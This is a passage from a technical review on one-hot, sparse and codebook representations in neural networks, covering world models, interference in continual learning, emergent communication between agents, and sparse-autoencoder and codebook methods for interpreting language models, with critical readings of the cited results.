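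A further experiment kept the quantizer and changed only how the codes were fed to the networks for reward, value and action. One-hot codes worked as well as rounded coordinates on every task except making a humanoid walk. They also slowed training, because 512 codes take 7,680 inputs in one-hot form and 1,024 as coordinates. In all these runs, the network that predicts the next state received coordinates. When it received one-hot codes instead, the agent did not learn the task at all.

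The studies may disagree because an agent in a grid world occupies one of several discrete squares, while a robot's joint can be at any angle. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, whereas rounding gives similar states nearby codes. A VQ-VAE's code vectors have no such built-in order, so Meyer and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how one-hot codes would perform against an ordered grid. Neither study tested its codes in the other's environments.

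The order of the codes also matters for planning. When their agent plans, Scannell and colleagues use the average of the codes, weighted by probability, because sampling would add unwanted randomness. Averaging blends possible outcomes again, but they think it works because the average of two ordered codes lies sensibly between them.

### Sparse codes and simpler world models

Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, proved that with enough units, a one-hot code makes even complicated dynamics linear. Assume that each action moves states in a predictable way, and that two states a distance r apart are at most Lr apart afterwards. The proof takes four steps:

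1. Divide the state space into N cells, so that every state is within a distance ε of the centre of its cell.
2. Represent each state by a one-hot vector z that marks its cell.
3. For each action a, build a matrix P(a) that has a 1 in row j and column i if the action takes the centre of cell i into cell j. Then P(a)z marks the predicted next cell.
4. The true state starts within ε of the centre, so it ends within Lε of where the centre would go. Rounding to the centre of the new cell adds at most ε. The total error is at most (L + 1)ε.

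The drawback is the number of units required. Halving the error on a grid takes four times as many cells for states with two coordinates and 64 times as many for states with six. Each action also needs its own N × N matrix. Any machine with finitely many states is linear in this sense, so the theorem replaces a complicated function with a very large table.

Kuang and colleagues therefore trained codes that were only partly sparse. About 28% to 63% of the units were active, and active units could take any positive value. They compared these codes with dense codes from a similar model on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, using the same encoder architecture and a range of predictors.

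| Predictor of the next code | Gain in success rate from sparse codes |
|---|---|
| Linear, sees one moment | None, both fail |
| Linear, sees three moments | 11 to 23 points |
| Linear step and one nonlinear layer | 24 to 57 points |
| Linear step that varies with the state, and one nonlinear layer | 36 to 45 points |
| Transformer with one or six layers | About none |

This matches what Meyer and colleagues found with one-hot codes. The form of the code matters when the predictor is barely powerful enough for the task, but makes little difference when the predictor has more capacity than it needs. On an easier navigation task, even the simplest linear predictor succeeded with both kinds of code.

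However, only the predictors for sparse codes ended in a function that sets negative outputs to 0. The "linear" predictor for sparse codes was therefore slightly nonlinear, which may account for some of its advantage. The pattern also depends on the dense model. Kuang and colleagues found that sparse codes had an advantage even with the six-layer transformer when compared with a different dense model, trained to keep its units varied and uncorrelated.

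Codes made of independent binary units are another option. In *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) trained a world model with 64 such units on pictures of a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. The puzzle has 181,440 reachable arrangements, so 18 bits could tell them apart. An agent planning with such a code can check whether two states are the same by comparing their bits. With continuous codes, small prediction errors would make exact matches unlikely.

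They also avoided the straight-through estimator by making two updates for each batch of data. The first trains only the predictor, on hard 0s and 1s. The second passes the units' probabilities through the whole model, so ordinary gradients can reach the encoder. This worked as well as straight-through or better. Unlike the blends that van den Oord and colleagues tried, these probabilities can't replace the hard code entirely, because the predictor also trains on hard codes.

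### Why sparse codes interfere less

A network that learns something new often gets worse at what it learned before. For a linear readout y = w·z, the amount of interference is easy to calculate. Suppose the output for code z is too low by e. A gradient step adds a multiple of z to the weights, and the step that removes the error exactly is Δw = ez/‖z‖². For another code z′, the output then changes by

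e·(z·z′)/‖z‖².

The ratio (z·z′)/‖z‖² therefore measures how much of the correction spills over. If no unit is active in both codes, the ratio is zero. For unrelated inputs and 1,024 units, the averages are as follows:

| Code | Average share of the correction that spills over |
|---|---|
| One winner among 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 32 groups of 32, one winner in each | 3% |
| Rectified units with random Gaussian scores | 32% |
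| Half the units at 1, the rest at 0 | 50% |

Dense codes don't always interfere this much. If their entries are random, with positive and negative values equally likely, the products in z·z′ mostly cancel, and the spillover is typically about 3% in either direction. Sparse codes have the advantage that most weights don't change at all.

A discrete key-value bottleneck extends this idea. A frozen encoder turns the input into a vector, the layer finds the nearest of many fixed keys, and the output is a learned value stored with that key. Training changes only the selected values, so a new task that uses different keys leaves the answers for old inputs unchanged, but one that needs different answers from the same keys overwrites the old values.

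The protection against interference also depends on keeping the encoder fixed. Its weights affect the response to every input, so further training can move old inputs into other cells, where they retrieve the wrong values. Reducing interference also reduces how much learning carries over between inputs, because learning about one input doesn't help with another when they have no active units in common.

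The calculation also supports Srivastava and colleagues' explanation of why their competing blocks reduced forgetting. Half the units were active for every input, so random codes would have interfered a great deal. Since forgetting fell, different digits must have activated different units.

Meyer and colleagues tested agents in grid worlds whose layout changed every 40,000 or 100,000 steps. Each agent learned from one of four kinds of code, and all the autoencoders had reached about the same loss before the agents started learning. One autoencoder produced sparse codes with graded values, which helps separate the effect of sparsity from that of the one-hot form.

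| Type of code | Reward per layout, wall with a gap | Reward per layout, key and door |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder, learned from reward alone | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Dense, continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse, continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| One-hot groups | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

The sparse continuous code had about two-thirds of the one-hot code's advantage over the dense code in the first world and about a third in the second. Sparsity seems to explain part of the benefit, and some other property of one-hot codes seems to explain the rest.

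But the test measured how fast the agents adapted, not how much they forgot, because earlier layouts were not deliberately repeated. The benefit also depended on the autoencoder's head start. When the autoencoder and the agent began training together in a single fixed layout, the one-hot code did worst of the three autoencoder codes because its autoencoder learned more slowly. Meyer and colleagues argue that an agent with a long life would make up for this slow start by adapting faster later.

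Codes can also index an agent's memories outside the network. *MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores facts from past conversations and gives each one a set of codes. It counts how often two codes occur in the same fact and uses the counts to find related facts whose wording differs from the question. With GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 78.4% of questions correctly on a test of long-term memory, compared with 61.0% for ordinary retrieval. It also rewrites conversations into short, self-contained facts and merges duplicates, so the codes may account for only part of the gain.

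### Discrete messages between agents

When two networks communicate through discrete symbols, researchers can check whether they develop something like words. In a typical game, a sender gets an image and sends a short message, and a receiver uses the message to pick the right image from a set. The networks can succeed with an arbitrary message for each kind of image, so they don't need separate words for "blue" or "triangle".

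Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) found in *CTD* that agents could learn such words if they trained in two steps. In the first, the sender sees several images that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages their vectors, which weakens the differences between the images and keeps what they have in common, and sends the nearest code vector as a one-word message. In the second, the agents use the same codebook to describe images with several properties, in combinations absent from the training data.

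The table compares agents that had taken the first step with agents that started from an untrained codebook. Word match measures how well the words correspond one-to-one to the properties, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Images | Accuracy, second step only | Accuracy, both steps | Word match, second step only | Word match, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with five properties | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
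| Coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On the first dataset, agents that had practised only single properties described new combinations perfectly, with no training in the second step. On the handwritten digits, skipping that step raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.89.

The QR codes encode the same kind of information as the objects in the first row, but their visual parts don't correspond to separate properties. The first step didn't help on them, and agents without it reached 0.98 accuracy with messages that had almost no word-like structure. Results were also weaker on photographs of everyday scenes.

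To produce words for separate properties, the agents needed both a discrete channel and groups of images chosen to share a property. When Carmeli and colleagues showed the sender one image at a time in the first step, the match between words and properties fell almost to chance. This agrees with Gutheil and colleagues' theorem, in which the tasks supply the information about which categories to separate. Carmeli and colleagues also set the number of words equal to the number of properties and fixed the length of each message in advance. Agents with unfamiliar data would have to work out both for themselves.

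## Using sparse and one-hot codes to interpret networks

Carmeli and colleagues could check their agents' words against a list of properties because they had written the list themselves. No such list exists for a language model, so researchers try to infer what the model represents by looking at which codes win on which inputs.

### Fitted codes and built-in codes

A fitted code describes a network that has finished training. The researcher records one layer's activations and trains a sparse autoencoder or a codebook on them, without changing the network. Because the network never uses the code, the code can miss some of the network's structure or include structure that isn't there.

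A built-in code is part of the network. The designer adds a winner-take-all layer and trains the network with it, so later layers receive the winner's code vector, and changing the winner changes the computation. But any conclusion applies to a network with this layer, which may work differently from one without it.

With either kind, an analyst who reads a unit as "chemistry" makes three claims, and each needs its own test:

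- **The name fits.** The unit wins on chemistry texts that played no part in choosing the name, and seldom on anything else.
- **Later layers use the unit.** The network might recognize chemistry from other activations and ignore this one.
- **Changing the unit has the effect that the name predicts.** Switching it off should harm answers about chemistry and leave other answers alone.

Shin and Kim (2026) give an example of the last test in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a top-k autoencoder with 12,288 units on the sentence vectors of a search system and used a language model to name the units. They then set the unit named "Industrial Safety" to zero for a query about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators. The top result, about safety in repair work, fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes to rules moved up. The effect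 matched the unit's name, though a single query can't show how often this happens.

### A codebook between two layers

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, so the same information appears at many layers. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, tried to gather these duplicates into one codebook. Their network receives the activations of one layer and predicts those of a layer four steps higher:

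1. The encoder mixes each activation vector x with a learned transformation of it, z = (1 − α)x + α·LN(Wx + b). LN rescales the vector to a standard size, and α can't exceed 0.5, which keeps z close to the original.
2. The layer finds the five code vectors nearest to z, out of 400, and in training draws one of them with a softmax of the negative squared distances. Running averages update the codebook.
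3. A six-layer transformer turns the sequence of code vectors into a prediction of the higher layer.

They applied it to four language models that sorted movie reviews into positive and negative, online comments into toxic and harmless, and news into four topics. These are the results for RoBERTa. Purity is the share of a code's words that come from its most common class. For texts with similar vocabulary, the overlap ratio compares how many codes two texts share when they are from the same class with how many they share when they are from different classes.

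| Texts | Purity | Purity by chance | Words whose main code depends on the class | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.69 | 0.50 | 76% | 4.3 |
| Online comments | 0.65 | 0.50 | 32% | 7.6 |
| News | 0.35 | 0.25 | 44% | 2.1 |

The word "entertainment", for instance, had one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the words assigned to the first code, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to the second. The codes therefore reflect context as well as spelling. But in movie reviews, almost a third of a typical code's words came from the other class. Even a code whose words all come from negative reviews may represent nothing more specific than "negative review".

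To test whether people could read the codes, Garg and colleagues showed 14 volunteers word clouds for 19 reviews, without the reviews themselves. The volunteers guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from an older clustering method. When language models rated the codes as explanations, the average rating was 1.89, slightly below the 2 that meant "fair", while the three rival methods scored between 1.68 and 1.82.

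Garg and colleagues also removed codes. For each text, they found the word that mattered most to the model's prediction and deleted the direction of that word's code vector from the vector for the whole text. A small classifier, trained on the unmodified vectors, then predicted the class. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, the deletion lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.8% to 5.9%. Accuracy was 81.9% after deleting a random direction and 62.0% after deleting the direction of another code in use, so the effect depended on the particular code.

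An accuracy of 5.9% is odd, however, because a classifier with no information about two classes should still be right about half the time. The deletion must have reversed the information rather than erased it. For example, suppose texts have vectors (10, 1) if positive and (10, −1) if negative, and the code vector for a strongly positive word is (10, 3). Deleting that direction from (10, 1) leaves about (0.55, −1.83), which the classifier labels negative.

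The test therefore shows that the code's direction is closely related to the class, but not that the code contains all the network's information about the class. It also measures the small classifier's predictions rather than the language model's. For the larger model LLaMA-2-7B, deletion lowered accuracy by only 2% to 13%.

### Eight symbols for a video model

In March 2026, Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, fitted a much smaller codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the representations of missing parts of a video. The model has no decoder that could turn its representations back into pictures. Liu froze it, projected its activations to 256 dimensions and trained eight code vectors on them. Five stayed in use, and the same code was the most common one for every action:

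| Action | Code 5 | Code 4 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bowling | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Marching | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Liu compared pairs of actions and reports that the codes carry 0.036 bits of information about archery versus bowling and 0.117 bits about archery versus marching. These figures match the shares in the table only if they are in nats rather than bits. Converted to bits, they are 0.052 and 0.169, out of the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common actions apart.

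The paper reports p-values of about 0.0001 for bowling and below 10⁻¹⁰ for marching. But Liu cautions that the tests treated each video's 1,568 patches as independent, although there were only nine or ten videos per action. With ten videos, the 10% for bowling is one video. For marching, three videos fall outside code 5, and three videos picked at random from the 20 would all belong to the same action 21% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance.

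Liu argues that freezing the model ensures that any structure in the codes comes from the model, but the fitting procedure also shapes the codes. Two of the three training settings Liu tried led to codebook collapse, and Liu acknowledges that quantization can impose boundaries on data that vary smoothly. The shared code may mean that the model represents all these actions in much the same way, as Liu believes, or only that eight codes are too few.

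### Explanations that depend on narrow wins

Researchers use sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers to draw attribution graphs, which estimate how each unit at one layer affects each unit at the next. These estimates use derivatives and assume that the same units keep winning. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, from November 2026, tests this assumption for top-k autoencoders.

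A winner's margin is the distance its score can fall before it drops out of the top k, and a loser's margin is the distance its score must rise to get in. With k = 2 and scores of (1, 2, −1, 0.5), unit 1, the weakest winner, and unit 4, the best loser, each have a margin of 0.5. Suppose switching off a unit in the earlier layer lowers unit 1's score by 0.3 and raises unit 4's by 0.3. The code changes from (1, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0, 0.8), but the graph predicts (0.7, 2, 0, 0). The prediction's error is 83% as long as the true change.

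Such errors are typical. In five public pairs of autoencoders, switching off one unit changed the next layer's winners in 74% to 89% of cases. When the winners changed, the units that joined or left the winning set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. In the main test, on the small language model Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 74% of the true change. Predicting the change in every score, including the losers', and then picking the top k again reduced the median error to 12%.

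The corrected graph was, however, worse than the ordinary graph at predicting the language model's behaviour. The test measured how strongly the model preferred the verb form that agreed with the subject. With the corrected codes inserted into the model, the corrected graph's average error in predicting the change in this preference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for assuming no change.

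When one unit replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction jumps, but the language model's own activation changes less. The part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct jumps in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. The list of winning units can therefore change a great deal when the model's activation has hardly changed.

The behavioural test covers one task and one small model, but the mechanism applies to hard top-k selection in general. An autoencoder that kept every positive score had a median error of only 7.5%, because its units switch on gradually from zero.

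### Building codes into a transformer

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) instead built the codes into the network. They fine-tuned transformers with a quantizer at each layer, which replaced continuous features with the sum of a few code vectors from a larger codebook. The networks lost only a little accuracy. One network was trained on sequences from a state machine with many more states than the network had neurons. Different states got different codes, and activating a state's code made the network behave as if the machine were in that state. In language models with up to 410 million parameters, they found codes for concepts such as months of the year, and could steer the topic of generated text by activating codes.

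In May 2026, Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, introduced a lighter intervention that adds codes to the residual stream without replacing anything. It divides a text into chunks of four tokens and gives each chunk one of 32 codes. At one chosen layer, the model adds the code's vector to the activations of all four tokens. Each training step has three parts:

1. A linear router computes the probability of each code from the activation at the chunk's first token, and the procedure draws several code sequences for the whole text.
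2. The language model runs once with each sequence. The procedure keeps the sequence a that gives the text x the highest probability, p(x|a).
3. Gradient descent updates the language model, the code vectors and the router together.

The loss is

−ln p(x) − ln[p(x|a)/stop(p(x))] − λ ln p(a|x) + μD.

The λ term trains the router to give the selected codes a higher probability. The method needs no straight-through estimator because no gradient has to pass through the choice of codes. Like REINFORCE, it uses only the loss to learn which codes to choose, but the router is trained only on the best of several draws. D penalizes using codes, and pairs of neighbouring codes, in the wrong proportions. The target distribution is like that of words in a language, with a few common codes and many rare ones.

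### Where the gain comes from

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned six language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 24 combinations, by 6.6 percentage points on average. They also trained a version with a single code, which adds the same learned vector to every chunk. These are the average gains in accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning:

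| Questions | One vector for every chunk | Choice of 32 codes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Science (ScienceQA) | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| All four | 2.4 | 6.6 |

Choosing among codes therefore accounts for about 4.2 of the 6.6 points, and 64 codes worked no better than 32.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not entirely fair. Yu and colleagues matched the training data and the number of updates, but the search runs the model several extra times per update. They also tried many layers for the codes and reported the best ScienceQA scores in the main results. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary fine-tuning gave 48.0%, the best layer gave 55.3%, and the other layers gave between 47.2% and 50.2%, so most of the gain depends on one layer. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, improved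 by at least 9.7 points at every layer they tried.

Removing parts of the method lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.0 points when only one code sequence was drawn, which leaves nothing to search, and by 6.9 when the method always used the code the router ranked highest. With an untrained router, it fell by 9.8 points in mathematics and 9.0 in science. Without the usage penalty, almost all the chunks used the same code.

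Some of these losses look too large. The ablation results for Qwen3-0.6B are listed for layer 14, where the full method scored 49.2% on ScienceQA, but the paper compares them with the full method's 55.3% at layer 1. If the listed layer is correct, removing the search lowered this model's ScienceQA score by 1.6 points, not 7.7.

In another ablation, Yu and colleagues trained the model only with codes, using −ln p(x|a) in place of the first two terms of the loss, and lost between 1.8 and 4.8 points on average, depending on the questions. This shows that it helps to train the model without codes as well. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of the full loss to comparing the model with and without codes, but that comparison can't affect training because stop(p(x)) contributes no gradient.

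### What the codes do in the language models

Yu and colleagues then switched off the codes in the trained models. These are the accuracies on ScienceQA:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With codes | Same model, codes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 72.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 80.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 38.0% | 49.1% | 36.2% |
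| Llama3.2-3B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 59.9% |

Without codes, most of the models performed about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. The codes account for much of the improvement, but most of the computation doesn't depend on them. Using random codes hurt performance less than removing the codes in all six models. In Qwen3-8B, random codes lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 17.4 points without codes, so part of the benefit comes from adding any of the learned vectors.

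The effects of single codes are harder to name. Switching off code 0 in Qwen3-0.6B lowered physics accuracy by 4.0 points but raised biology accuracy by 3.6. Yu and colleagues examined three biology questions that the model got right only with the code off. All three asked for a genotype, such as "FF", but with the code on, the model had answered with a visible trait, such as "short fur". This suggests a name for the code, but they chose the questions because the answers had changed, and they did not test whether the name predicts the code's effect on new questions.

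### Specialists and a catch-all in an arithmetic network

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the steps of the calculation are known. Yu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters to add and subtract six-digit numbers. It selected one of 30 codes for each digit of the answer.

The difficult cases are chains of digit pairs that sum to 9. In 959,271 + 040,756, the tens digits sum to 12 and produce a carry. The next four pairs all sum to 9, so the carry passes through each of them and the answer is 1,000,027. The network has to track the carry through all four pairs to get the first digit right.

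The network used 23 of its codes, and most of these had at least 70% of their wins on one kind of step. The purest code won 719 times, and 94% of those wins were on carries passing through a 9. The network was trained without labels for the steps.

By contrast, the most frequent code won 6,359 times across five positions of the answer, and no kind of step accounted for more than 24% of its wins. With 2,600 test problems and at most seven digits in each answer, this code covered at least a third of all digits, while the purest code covered about 4%. Counting specialist codes therefore exaggerates how much of the calculation an analyst can read. The purity figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives both 84% and 24% for the same code.

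This network depends on its codes far more than the language models do. Shuffling the codes within each problem lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 26.6%, and random codes lowered it to 12.3%. Replacing every code with the same placeholder lowered it to 0.1%, though some of that drop may come from giving the network a kind of input that was not used in training.

Yu and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes by changing one code. In the three positions where carries mattered most, 27% to 31% of the wrong answers had at least one replacement that fixed them. But they found these by trying all 29 alternatives and checking each against the correct answer, so this doesn't show that an analyst could choose the right replacement from the codes' meanings. The best single rule, replacing one particular code with another in one position, fixed ten wrong answers and made five correct ones wrong.

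### Are one-hot codes interpretable by design?

A one-hot code is easier to analyze in some ways because each input has exactly one winner. An analyst can count how often a code coincides with a category and can replace the code without choosing a threshold, though the code may still have more than one meaning. With a sparse autoencoder, the analyst must choose how many units to remove, and the result can depend on that choice. When Garg and colleagues edited BERT's vectors for movie reviews by removing directions that a sparse autoencoder had found, the classifier's accuracy was 69% with one unit's direction removed, 50% with five and 47% with ten.

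The catch-all code in the arithmetic network shows that a discrete code can mean several things. So does a unit that Shin and Kim found, which responds to Ajax the football club, Ajax the ship and Ajax the Greek hero. (An analyst could rescue that unit by naming it after the word "Ajax", but its effect on a search would still mix three subjects.)

Codes that have to cover too much can't be specific, and one of 32 codes carries at most 5 bits about four tokens of text. A larger codebook could help, but a network may not make full use of it. The arithmetic network had seven spare codes and still used a catch-all. Garg and colleagues found that tripling their codebook from 400 to 1,200 vectors raised the usage perplexity only from 139 to 185.

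Another reply is that codes, like words, become more specific in combination. In Yu and colleagues' test on ScienceQA, longer sequences of codes were more likely to occur within a single topic. This supports the reply, but ScienceQA repeats whole passages across questions, so a long sequence may identify a repeated passage rather than a concept.

An autoencoder may also find different units when it is trained a second time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compared six runs with different random starting weights. Matching units one to one recovered 22% of a run's attribution graph, while describing each unit as a combination of several from the other run recovered 57%. Only 20% of the units' decoder vectors had a single counterpart. The runs had learned much of the same structure but divided it differently among their units, so it is risky to treat any one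 unit as a natural part of the network.

Much of the disagreement between runs also came from units that won or lost narrowly. For the units that won in one run, combinations of all the other run's units recovered 85% of the graph, but combinations of only that other run's winners recovered 47%. Adding the 10% of losers that came closest to winning made up 73% of the difference.

These figures are for top-k codes. Neither Garg and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report whether their discrete codes keep the same meanings across runs. Garg and colleagues repeated the removal test with three random seeds and got almost identical results for RoBERTa on movie reviews, but different codebooks could produce the same drop in accuracy. Gutheil and colleagues' theorem guarantees the same categories in every run, apart from their order, but only when the network solves suitable tasks perfectly.

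The last objection is that information can bypass the code. In Garg and colleagues' system, the decoder also receives the encoder's outputs before quantization. They argue that this path can carry low-level detail and leave the codebook to represent concepts. But nothing forces that division, and a good prediction of the higher layer doesn't show that the codes contributed to it. Even more information can bypass the codes in the language models in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, because the whole residual stream continues past them. With the codes off, these models still correctly answered most of the questions they had answered correctly with the codes on.

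A designer can prevent information from bypassing the winner-take-all competition by sending everything through it, as Gutheil and colleagues did, although spare units can still leak information between groups.
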